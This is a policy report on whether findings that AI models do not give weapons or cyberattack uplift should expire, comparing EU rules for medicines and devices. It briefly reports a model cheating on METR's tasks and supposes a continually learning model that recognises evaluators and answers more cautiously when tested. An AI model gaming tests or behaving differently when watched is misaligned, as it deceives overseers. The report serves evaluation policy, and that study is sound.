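# Should AI weapons-uplift findings expire? Validity periods, post-market surveillance and airworthiness directives as models

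## What a weapons-uplift finding says and what it rests on

An AI weapons-uplift finding is a recorded judgment on whether a particular AI model gives people material help towards making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Developers publish such findings when they release large language models (LLMs), and government institutes and outside evaluators produce them as well. A company may use a finding to decide whether to release a model. Each finding covers one model or group of models, tested in one way at one time, but models, tests and the surrounding world all change afterwards. Regulators of medicines, medical devices and aircraft face the same problem with their approvals. Some approvals lapse after a fixed term, others stand until evidence of harm emerges, and an aviation authority can order owners to correct a fault in an aircraft type it certified years earlier. Which arrangement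 would suit uplift findings depends on what kind of judgment a finding is.

### Uplift and elicitation

Uplift is how much more able a person is to carry out a harmful task with an AI model than without it. A model that accurately states dangerous facts may therefore give no uplift if a search engine turns up the same facts. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define material uplift as an increase over what an adversary could achieve with public tools such as internet search, open literature and community forums. They require the increase to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

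Researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights asked people with little or no training in the relevant science to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some had a pre-release model and others had only a search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. For the other three kinds, the result might support a clearing finding, meaning a judgment that the model stays below whatever level of help the rules prohibit. But failing to confirm uplift is a weaker result than establishing its absence, and a small or careless study is especially likely to fail to confirm it.

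A finding also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples) and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. In one early test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws, a common kind of memory error, in a cybersecurity benchmark. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use the case to argue that a test can prove a model has an ability, which sets a lower bound on its capabilities, but cannot set an upper bound. Testers cannot tell whether one more technique would have drawn out more.

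Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception in principle. Where the danger is misuse by people, evaluators need only find whatever an attacker could get out of the model, so a team that reliably outperforms attackers could clear the model. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current teams meet that standard. It is harder to meet for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because attackers then work under much the same conditions as the testers. I would therefore read a clearing finding as showing only that these testers, with the effort and tools they used, did not get prohibited help out of this model.

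### Who issues findings

Developers publish their findings in the system cards or model reports that accompany a release. A current example is Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which rates Beam, the company's first open-weight model, as "Limited" in four risk categories, including biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber offence. "Limited" means that the model does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence, or materially expand threats, relative to comparable open-weight models.

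The rating depends heavily on that last phrase. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses, Beam answered 61% correctly, and 31% is enough to beat the median expert biologist. It came first among 13 open models, but the next four scored within a point of it, so on this measure Beam added little to what anyone could already download. A regulator who compared Beam with a search engine instead might have reached a different rating from the same scores. Reflection AI also cautions that its other knowledge tests do not measure whether a model improves a user's performance in the laboratory.

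Outside evaluators offer a second opinion, usually with little time and limited access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Evaluators often get "black-box" access, which lets them question a model and read its answers but not inspect or fine-tune its internals. These limits raise the risk of a false negative, in which a dangerous ability goes unnoticed, and that is the error that matters for a finding that clears a model.

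Governments publish some results through national AI safety institutes, and they also see material that the public does not. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers share details of their evaluations with these institutes. California's SB 53 gives the state a checking role. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a division of labour in which developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify their claims.

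### One finding in full

An uplift result depends on many details of the trial that produced it, as the largest public trial of its kind shows. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet with LLM tools blocked. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, the participants worked alone, four hours a day, on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence.

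The tasks were accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus commonly used as a laboratory tool, and measuring RNA. Participants received goals and an inventory list that included irrelevant reagents, but no protocols. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The researchers had decided in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed the three middle tasks, the core of the sequence. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with LLMs divided by the rate without, was 0.79, where 1 means no effect. Its 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large handicap to more than a doubling in the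 success rate.

Because so few people finished, the team also ran a post-hoc analysis that pooled all five tasks. It estimated the effect of LLM access on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals measure different things and share an upper end by coincidence.) The estimated probability that the effect was above 1 was 85.5%. The LLM group also tended to do better on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the LLM group succeeded about six days sooner.

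The trial is weak evidence of no uplift and somewhat better evidence against very large uplift. Its planners expected success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core sequence.

The finding might change if any of four conditions changed. The first is the models. Participants could switch freely among the leading systems of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added partway through, Opus 4.1 four days before the end, so nobody can attribute the result to a single model. The developers' safety classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests, were off.

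The finding also depends on the participants, who had four hours of training in using LLMs. Two in five of the LLM group never uploaded an image for analysis. More practised users might have got more help, although heavier use did not predict success in cell culture. User skill was not the only limit. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. A newer model that made fewer such mistakes could help the same novices more.

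An uplift finding also depends on what the LLM is compared with. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, which suggests that the internet alone was a strong alternative for learning hands-on skills. The gap can be quite different on computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, discusses the trial alongside a study of eight sets of such tasks, in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

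Finally, the trial's results are specific to the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating them as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, and add that biosecurity policy "cannot be a static determination based on current models".

### What a finding must record

Anyone who relies on a finding without repeating the test needs these conditions in writing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard that meets part of this need. It lists what a model report should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks, including the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the elicitation methods, the uncertainty and the human baseline. Seven fields seem essential for an uplift finding, and the two examples above fill them very differently.

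| Field | Trial by Hong and colleagues | Beam rating by Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Current models from three developers; two more added mid-trial | Beam, 501.3 billion parameters |
| Tools | LLMs in a browser, plus the ordinary web | None for knowledge questions; coding tools, and web search in one task, for agent tests |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | Trained to refuse harmful requests; refused 4.9% of questions on one biology test |
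| Elicitation effort | Four hours' training, then the novices' own prompting | Highest reasoning setting, three runs per automated test |
| Comparison | Internet with LLMs blocked | 12 other open models; expert scores on some tests |
| Date | 26 June to 22 August 2025 | Report of November 2026 |
| Confidence | About 1.4 times, interval 0.74 to 2.62 | Ten-item agent tests limit the conclusions |

A finding also needs a stated threshold above which uplift is prohibited. Hong and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on how much novice uplift is meaningful. If a rule set the threshold at a doubling of success, their best estimate would fall below it and the top of their interval above it, so whether the models passed would depend on which figure the rule used.

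The checklist by McCaslin and colleagues has no line for an expiry date, but two of its items bear on time. A statement of what evidence would falsify the report's conclusions would help an authority decide when to look at a finding again, and a prediction of near-term performance would help it choose how long the finding should last. A report that completes every field could still contain a false finding, because the standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests.

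### When other states must rely on it

The fields matter most when the reader of a finding is another government. Suppose states agreed to ban AI systems that give material help with weapons, and each had a national authority to test the models developed on its territory. State A's authority clears a model and shows the finding to State B as proof of compliance. State B probably cannot repeat the tests, because the developer guards the model's parameters and the test materials may be hazardous. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show sensitive details to an independent third party, which then vouches for them in the report. Rival states would have to negotiate the choice of that third party.

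No such treaty regime exists as of November 2026, as far as the public record shows. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls demands for an agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". He argues that an agreement would need a shared perception of the threat, and that China and Russia appear unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. He also recalls that China, in conventional arms talks, proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. A state could do the same with uplift by choosing a prohibited level or a comparison group under which its own models would pass.

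Arms-control efforts in related areas give little encouragement for a treaty. The ban on biological weapons binds 189 countries but has no independent inspection body (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with an agreement to keep talking until 2028 but no commitment to binding rules (AP, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Those talks concern machines that select targets, not chatbots that advise people. The treaty discussed below is therefore hypothetical, though the tests and findings it would depend on are real.

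### Two rules and a fictional Model M

Such a treaty would have to settle how long a clearing finding counts. Under an expiry rule, the finding lapses after a set period, say twelve months, unless the authority renews it. Under open-ended validity with reopening, the finding stands until new evidence leads an authority to examine it again and suspend, change or withdraw it.

This report compares the three approaches using a fictional language model, M, and invented figures. A company in State A runs M on its own servers. In month 0, State A's authority tests version 1 with its safeguards off and web search on. Novices who use M succeed at a set of laboratory tasks 1.3 times as often as novices with the internet alone, and the upper end of the uncertainty interval is 1.8. The treaty prohibits uplift of 2 or more and applies that limit to the upper end, so the authority clears M and sends the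 finding to State B.

Under a twelve-month expiry rule, M has no valid clearance after month 12 unless State A has renewed it. The lapse would leave State B with no current finding to rely on, but it would not be a finding that M is dangerous. Under the reopening rule, the month 0 finding still counts in month 40 if nobody has produced grounds to revisit it. If State B doubts the finding in month 12, the expiry rule lets it wait for State A's renewal, while the reopening rule requires it to produce evidence about a model it may never have been allowed to test.

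## How an uplift finding becomes outdated

Suppose State A clears Model M in month 0, and in month 12 someone discovers that the model more than doubles novices' success rate. The discrepancy has four broad possible explanations, and each calls for a different response.

| What happened | Was the finding true in month 0? | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| The developer changed M | Yes, of the version tested | Test the new version |
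| M stayed the same, but people learned to get more out of it | Only for the methods testers then used | Test the old version again with the new methods |
| The test was faulty, or a better one replaced it | Perhaps not | Correct the scores, or repeat the work with the better test |
| The world around M changed | Yes | Repeat the comparison with people who lack M, and check who can use it |

### The developer changed the model

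The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that runs from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

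AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved state) of the same model. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, this checkpoint finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which is an attack on industrial systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had never completed that simulation.

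With only ten attempts, a gap this large in the newer checkpoint's favour would turn up by chance roughly one time in five even if the two checkpoints were equally able. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the April release of Mythos Preview as much stronger than an early internal checkpoint. Both versions were called Mythos Preview. Epoch AI points out that people who argued that Mythos Preview was hardly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks were not necessarily wrong, because some published tests had used the early version.

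AISI's April result is still true of the checkpoint it tested, and it misleads only readers who apply it to a later version with the same name. If State A reports a finding about "Model M" when it should specify "Model M, version 1", State B cannot tell that the developer has since changed the model.

A developer can change more than a model's parameters. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists other changes after release that justify a new test, including new tools such as web search, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can consider at once), and an interface that lets customers fine-tune the model. Developers also change safeguards. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra, it expected the initial safeguards to obstruct users more than it ultimately intended, and it planned to keep adjusting them. A finding that cleared a model by relying on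 such safeguards would weaken each time the developer relaxed them. State A tested M with its safeguards off, so changes to them cannot undo its finding.

A stronger successor does not make a finding about an older model outdated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on "The Last Ones", and that result remained correct for Opus 4.6 after Mythos Preview averaged 22. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That estimate describes how quickly new models overtake old ones, not how quickly findings about old models become outdated.

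### Testers learned to get more out of the same model

A finding can also become outdated without any change to the model's parameters. This happened to a finding about GPT-4 Turbo when Project Naptime gave the model better tools. Newer evidence concerns how long testers let a model work. They usually cap the number of tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes, to keep tests affordable and comparable.

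UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much test results depend on the cap on tokens per task. AISI measures a model's time horizon on cyber tasks, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. No model that AISI tested finished "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure, even though an attacker who used more tokens could succeed.

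*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by UK AISI and the evaluation firm Irregular, found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attacker could probably afford the larger budget, since an attempt capped at 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could push it over a risk threshold.

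There is also no obvious token budget at which testers can stop. Each doubling of tokens added about the same amount to the success rate. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper on AISI's network simulations, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found no plateau.

These results may not carry over to biological or chemical weapons. AISI saw the largest gains on tasks where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. On HealthBench, a test of healthcare questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. Someone growing cells in a laboratory waits days for feedback, so a bigger token budget may do less to undermine a biological finding than a cyber one.

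Attackers can also adapt the system around a model. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) examines what an adversary could do with computing equivalent to eight hours on one H100, a specialised AI chip. The initial agent solved 58% of a set of hacking exercises in a single attempt. This much computing improved its results significantly, especially where it could start each attempt afresh. Refining the prompt over several rounds worked better than repeating the same attempt many times. Testers who only rerun a model and count the successes can therefore miss gains that an attacker could get with little computing.

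Fine-tuning makes it harder to tell whether testers learned more about a model or the model itself changed. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes treating training as elicitation if it only makes a model do more reliably what it could already do, and as capability creation if it extends the range of things the model can do at all. The training method alone does not determine which has happened, although an update that keeps the model close to the original mostly changes how likely it is to do things it could already do.

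For State A, elicitation would mean that its testers missed a dangerous ability the model already had in month 0. Creation would mean that the finding was right about version 1 and that someone has since built a different model. The distinction would matter less if M were an open-weight model, because anyone could do the extra training. The finding would then have to cover what an attacker could add with a realistic budget, which buys more as computing gets cheaper.

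Some developers acknowledge that their tests depend on current methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that prepares a model for testing with "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" in mind (scaffolding is the software that lets a model act in steps and use tools). This practice is sensible, but the result may be outdated by the following year if better tools have appeared.

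OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how quickly more testing can change a judgment. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber risk if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was at this level.

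Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as the company's first Critical model. In the meantime, experts had tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks, including one that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the host computer.

The August statement expressed doubt, so the September one did not prove it false. Better testing may not fully explain the change. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training over the summer and then resumed smaller-scale work, so the two judgments may be about slightly different checkpoints. Still, a developer that had treated its first results as settled would have released the model with weaker protections than its own framework required.

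### The test was wrong, or a better one replaced it

The evaluation non-profit METR also measures time horizons, mainly on software tasks and at a 50% success rate. These horizons measure what a model can do on its own, not uplift. They are useful here because METR has measured some models more than once and published the differences. Its results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 show how much a measurement can differ when only the test changes.

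| Measurement of Claude Opus 4.5 | Tasks | Test software | Estimate in minutes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 170 | Vivaria | 289 | 110 to 1,268 |
| Same tasks, new software | 170 | Inspect | 270 | 106 to 1,258 |
| New task suite, January 2026 | 228 | Inspect | 320 | 170 to 729 |
| After the correction of March 2026 | 228 | Inspect | about 294 | about 162 to 624 |

METR (2026) rebuilt its task suite in January, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, and others were easy to pass by cheating. The changes raised Opus 4.5's result by 11% and GPT-5's by 55%, and lowered the result of one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

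Then, on 3 March, METR fixed a mistake in the formula that turns test results into horizons. A penalty in the formula had made the fitted curves too shallow, which made the strongest models' horizons too long. METR (2026) reports that the fix cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The last row of the table comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary page whose writer read METR's data file in October.

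A rule that prohibited time horizons of 300 minutes or more would have allowed Opus 4.5 in December, prohibited it in January and allowed it again in March, although Anthropic had changed nothing. METR's estimates do not contradict one another, because their intervals overlap almost entirely. Under a rule based on the upper end of the interval, like the one in the treaty that covers M, a more precise test could clear a model that a less precise one had held back. The upper end for Opus 4.5 fell by about half over the same period, mostly because the new suite has more long tasks and so gives a tighter estimate.

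Tests also become outdated. OpenAI replaced one of its cyber benchmarks after Astra scored 100% on it, because it was worried about contamination, meaning that the answers might have been in the model's training data. Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so a finding that a model exceeds the limit can be as outdated as a finding that it is within the limit.

Very capable models exceed the range that tests can measure. METR (2026) reported in February that even its enlarged suite was nearly saturated, and it now warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR declined to endorse any figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on tasks. According to Metavert, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

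An evaluator that discovers a fault in its test can sometimes rescore its stored runs, as METR did in March. If the fault is in the tasks themselves, the evaluator needs access to the model to test it again. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models on its original list, in part because some were no longer publicly available. State A could face the same obstacle with version 1 of M unless the treaty required the developer to keep a copy.

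### The world around the model changed

Uplift is a comparison, so it can change even when the model and the test don't. Say that in month 0, 10% of novices succeed with the internet alone and 13% succeed with M, a ratio of 1.3. Then several websites take down the instructions that the internet group had relied on. That group's success rate drops to 6%, while novices with M still succeed 13% of the time because M supplies the same instructions. The ratio is now about 2.2, so M exceeds the treaty's limit.

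The ratio can also fall. If a free open-weight model raises the internet group to 13%, M gives no uplift, even though the world is more dangerous than it was in month 0. This could happen quickly, since UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. The treaty would have to specify whether the comparison group may use open-weight models, and whether their release can make a prohibited model permitted.

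Access to a model also changes. Anthropic gave the stronger version of Mythos Preview to participants in the Project Glasswing programme. OpenAI planned to let a small group of testers use Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, then widen access for defensive work. A judgment that a model is safe enough for vetted professionals to use does not cover the wider group who may get it a few months later, even if the help it gives each person stays the same.

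Test participants also change. Novices recruited two years after the trial by Hong and colleagues may have far more practice using LLMs. Cyber defenses change too. Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during one of its tests, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. Once users install the fixes, those two attacks will no longer work, and a finding based on them would overstate the danger.

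### Models that keep learning after release

Developers today train a model, freeze its parameters, evaluate it and release it. Conversations with users do not alter the parameters, so evaluators and users interact with the same model until the developer issues an update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if a model could change without its developer deciding to change it.

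Under continual learning, a model would keep adjusting its parameters while people used it. The Initiative's example is a coding assistant that learns whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting those flaws. Other users object when it refuses their requests, usually for good reasons, so it learns to give way more often. After six months its parameters differ from those evaluators tested, although nobody has released a new version. The Initiative concludes that an evaluation of such a model, for example of whether it helps with biological weapons, "has a half-life".

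Testing more often would only partly solve the problem, because a model that learns from every interaction also learns from its tests. It might come to recognise an evaluator's style of questioning and answer more cautiously than it would for anyone else. The Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state and automatically re-evaluating it if it exceeds that limit. It also suggests logging what the model has learned, separating the parts that learn from the parts that hold safety behaviour, and certifying the model continuously. It concedes that none of these measures is fully developed, and says that continual learning at scale has not reached frontier models and is probably some way off.

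The argument is persuasive for models that learn, but evaluations of frozen models can also become outdated. In both the token-budget results and the GPT-4 Turbo case, measured ability rose while the parameters stayed the same. This contradicts the Initiative's view that an evaluation of a frozen model stays valid until the next update.

The Initiative also excludes memory features and document retrieval, because they don't change the model's parameters and a developer can delete a harmful document. That is a good reason to think such features are easier to repair, but they can still increase uplift. If M kept notes on a user's failed experiments, it might give better advice on the next one than it gave in State A's test. A drift limit that applied only to parameters would not cover this increase.

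### How fast findings go stale

The idea of a half-life can be made exact. Assume that State A's finding is true in month 0 and that in every month afterwards it has the same small chance, L, of becoming false. The probability that it is still true after t months is then exp(−L t), where exp is the exponential function. The probability that it is stale is the remainder:

P(stale after t months) = 1 − exp(−L t)

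If L = 0.03, the finding has about a 3% chance each month of becoming outdated. The probability that it is outdated is then 16% after 6 months, 30% after 12 and 51% after 24. Its half-life, when this probability reaches one half, is about 23 months.

If several causes act independently, their rates add up. Suppose that model changes, better elicitation and changes in the outside world each contribute 0.01 a month. If State A re-tested M after every change by the developer, and the tests were always accurate, it would remove the first contribution. The other 0.02 would remain, because the other two causes don't appear in the developer's list of updates. The probability that the finding is outdated at 12 months would fall from 30% to 21%.

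The formula also assumes that the finding was true at the start, but faulty tests or weak elicitation can make it false from the beginning. If the chance of such an initial error is 10%, the probability that the finding is wrong at 12 months rises from 30% to 37%. The risk of an initial error doesn't depend on the finding's age, so a shorter validity period reduces it only if the renewal uses a better test than the original did.

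Nobody knows the value of L for uplift findings, and the 0.03 is only an illustration. To estimate L, evaluators would have to re-test the same versions of many models they had cleared, at intervals and with improved methods, and record when each one crossed the limit. Most published results come from new models tested once. Even a re-test that put a model over the limit would show only that the earlier finding had failed at some point since the previous test.

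Even if an authority followed 20 cleared models for a year and none failed, the data would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 0.012 a month, which means a 14% chance that a finding is outdated after a year. That calculation assumes the models fail independently, but a new attack tool can work on many models at once, so an authority might see no failures for eleven months and several in the twelfth.

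The rate is also unlikely to stay constant for a single model, because it depends on how close the model is to the limit. The upper end for M is 1.8 and the limit is 2. If better elicitation raised that upper end by 1% a month, it would cross the limit between months 10 and 11. The chance that the finding was false would be zero before the crossing and 100% after it, whereas the formula with L = 0.03 gives 28% at month 11. A model that started at 1.1 would take about five years to reach the limit at the same pace.

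## Fixed validity periods: what renewal checks and when it fails

Nobody knows how quickly uplift findings become false, so an authority cannot calculate when to review one. An expiry rule sets the date in advance instead. EU regulators of medicines and medical devices have long used such rules, but EU lawmakers are now dismantling the system because they think it costs too much. Meanwhile, the organisations that run the web's security certificates are making validity periods much shorter, because they have found no other dependable way to get rid of bad certificates.

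### From application to renewal or lapse

All these schemes follow the same steps. A law or an authority sets the term. Before it ends, the holder of the approval applies for renewal and submits evidence. A reviewer examines the evidence and renews the approval, attaches conditions to it or refuses. If the holder doesn't apply, the approval lapses without a decision.

For example, if State A clears Model M for twelve months and the developer applies for renewal in month 8, the authority has four months for its review.

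An end date limits how long a false finding can survive, provided that the renewal would notice the error. Say that a finding becomes false at some random point in a term of T months, and that each renewal notices this with probability d. On average, half a term passes before the next renewal. Every renewal that misses the error adds a whole term. The average detection delay, meaning the time between a finding becoming false and someone establishing that it is false, is then:

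detection delay = T/2 + T(1 − d)/d

| Term | Share of errors that each renewal notices | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | All | 6 months |
| 12 months | Half | 18 months |
| 12 months | One in five | 54 months |
| 60 months | All | 30 months |

A careless yearly renewal can therefore be slower to catch a false finding than a thorough one every five years. d depends on what the reviewer examines. If State A's authority only rereads its test report from month 0, it will miss almost everything that has happened since, and M could pass any number of renewals on a false finding. If the authority repeats the old test with the old prompts and token budget, it will notice a change in the model but miss better elicitation. To catch both, it has to test the current model with current methods, against a current comparison group.

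The formula also treats each renewal as an independent chance to find the error, which is too optimistic if the authority repeats a faulty test.

### Medicines: one renewal, then none

Under Regulation 726/2004, a company's first EU-wide authorisation to sell a medicine lasts five years. At least nine months before it ends, the company sends the European Medicines Agency (EMA) a consolidated file on the medicine's quality, safety and efficacy, including an evaluation of reports of suspected side effects. EMA reassesses whether the benefits outweigh the risks. If they do, the European Commission renews the authorisation, normally without an end date. The Commission can instead set one more five-year term for reasons related to safety monitoring, for example if too few patients have taken the medicine.

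A single renewal makes sense if a regulator is least certain at the start. Companies usually test a new medicine on a few thousand people at most before approval. Over the next five years many more people take it, and rarer side effects come to light. The molecule stays the same, so the regulator knows more about it after five years than at approval, and later reviews would usually find less.

The EU sets a much shorter term, one year, when it approves a medicine on incomplete evidence. This conditional marketing authorisation lets a company sell a medicine that meets an unmet medical need before finishing its studies. At each annual renewal, EMA checks whether the company is carrying out the studies it promised and whether those obligations should change. A company that applies on time keeps its authorisation until the Commission decides, so a slow review doesn't interrupt patients' treatment.

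On 11 December 2025, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a reform that will end the general five-year renewal. Authorisations will have no end date by default, but EMA's scientific committees will still be able to require a renewal on safety grounds. EMA welcomed the change, which it said would avoid "unnecessary administrative burden".

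The Council formally adopted its position on the EU pharmaceutical package on 28 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Pharmaceutical Package* (2026). The Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November. Its President announced that the package counted as adopted on the basis of the earlier agreement, according to the Parliament's Finnish-language press release *EU:n lääkealaa koskevat uudet säännöt* (2026). The new laws enter into force twenty days after publication in the EU's Official Journal and generally apply 24 months later, so the five-year renewal will probably remain in use until the end of 2028 or later.

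Whether patients lose anything depends on how often a renewal changed something, such as a warning on the leaflet or the authorisation itself. EMA's announcement contains no such count, so its description of renewals as unnecessary is a judgment. Even a count might understate the effect of renewals, because a company may improve or withdraw a weak product before the renewal date, and the regulator would not record that as a result of the renewal requirement.

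There is nevertheless a good argument for EMA's view. Companies send EMA safety reports throughout a medicine's life, and the EU can reassess, suspend or withdraw an authorisation at any time. Much of a renewal file therefore repeats evidence that EMA has already seen. The argument depends on this continuing flow of evidence, and State A has nothing comparable for M. If nobody tests M again, the authority will know no more about M's uplift in month 60 than in month 0.

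### Medical devices: too few reviewers

The EU sorts medical devices, from sticking plasters to pacemakers, into classes by risk. For all but the simplest, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess such products. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, a certificate lasts at most five years. It can be renewed any number of times but never becomes permanent.

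Device renewals also cover more than medicine renewals do. Annex VII of the regulation requires the manufacturer to summarise every change to the device, the experience gained since it went on sale, and changes in medical, scientific and technical knowledge, such as new treatments and changes in test methods. These topics closely match the ways an uplift finding becomes outdated. A new treatment can make an unchanged device a poor choice, much as a change in what novices can find online can alter M's uplift.

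The new regulation set stricter rules and applied them to devices already on sale, so thousands of products needed new certificates. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) acknowledges that the number of notified bodies, which issue the certificates, was "very low" at the start, which caused bottlenecks. There are now 51 for medical devices in general and 19 for in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood.

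Certificates issued under the old rules were due to become void by May 2024. Fearing that hospitals would run short of devices, lawmakers extended the deadline in 2023 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class. They extended the deadlines for in vitro diagnostics twice. The Commission now calls the repeated extensions "only a short-term solution".

Those deadlines were for the changeover between two sets of rules, so the extensions are not direct evidence about ordinary five-year renewals. They do suggest what happens when many certificates expire before reviewers are ready. Letting the certificates lapse would have taken devices away from patients because of a review backlog, whether or not the devices were safe. Extending them kept devices on sale without the stricter assessment for up to four and a half years longer than planned. Lawmakers attached conditions to the extension,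 including that manufacturers apply for a new certificate in time, but manufacturers have less reason to take a deadline seriously once it has been moved.

#### Why renewals pile up

The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), a staff paper accompanying the proposal, criticises the system for requiring routine recertification and annual audits regardless of a product's risk or a manufacturer's record. This work arrives in peaks, which leave notified bodies less time for new products.

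Shortening the term can create a backlog of assessments. Suppose that State A's authority can complete 40 assessments a year, that developers submit 30 new models a year, and that each model stays in use for two years. With a two-year term, the authority has only the 30 first assessments to do each year. With a one-year term, each model also needs a renewal after one year, so the yearly workload rises to 60 and the backlog grows by 20 assessments a year.

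The authority could hire more testers, review each model less thoroughly, let clearances lapse, or extend them. Less thorough reviews would lower d and so lengthen the detection delay, which could cancel the benefit of the shorter term. With a five-year term, no model in this example would come up for renewal. The EU's terms for medicines and devices are too long to affect a product with such a short life.

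#### What would replace recertification

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to replace the five-year limit with periodic reviews by notified bodies, "proportionate to the risk" of the device. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* notes that these bodies could still suspend or withdraw a certificate, or restrict a device's intended purpose. The EU rules apply in Northern Ireland. Great Britain keeps a five-year maximum for its own certificates, but its regulator is considering a similar change.

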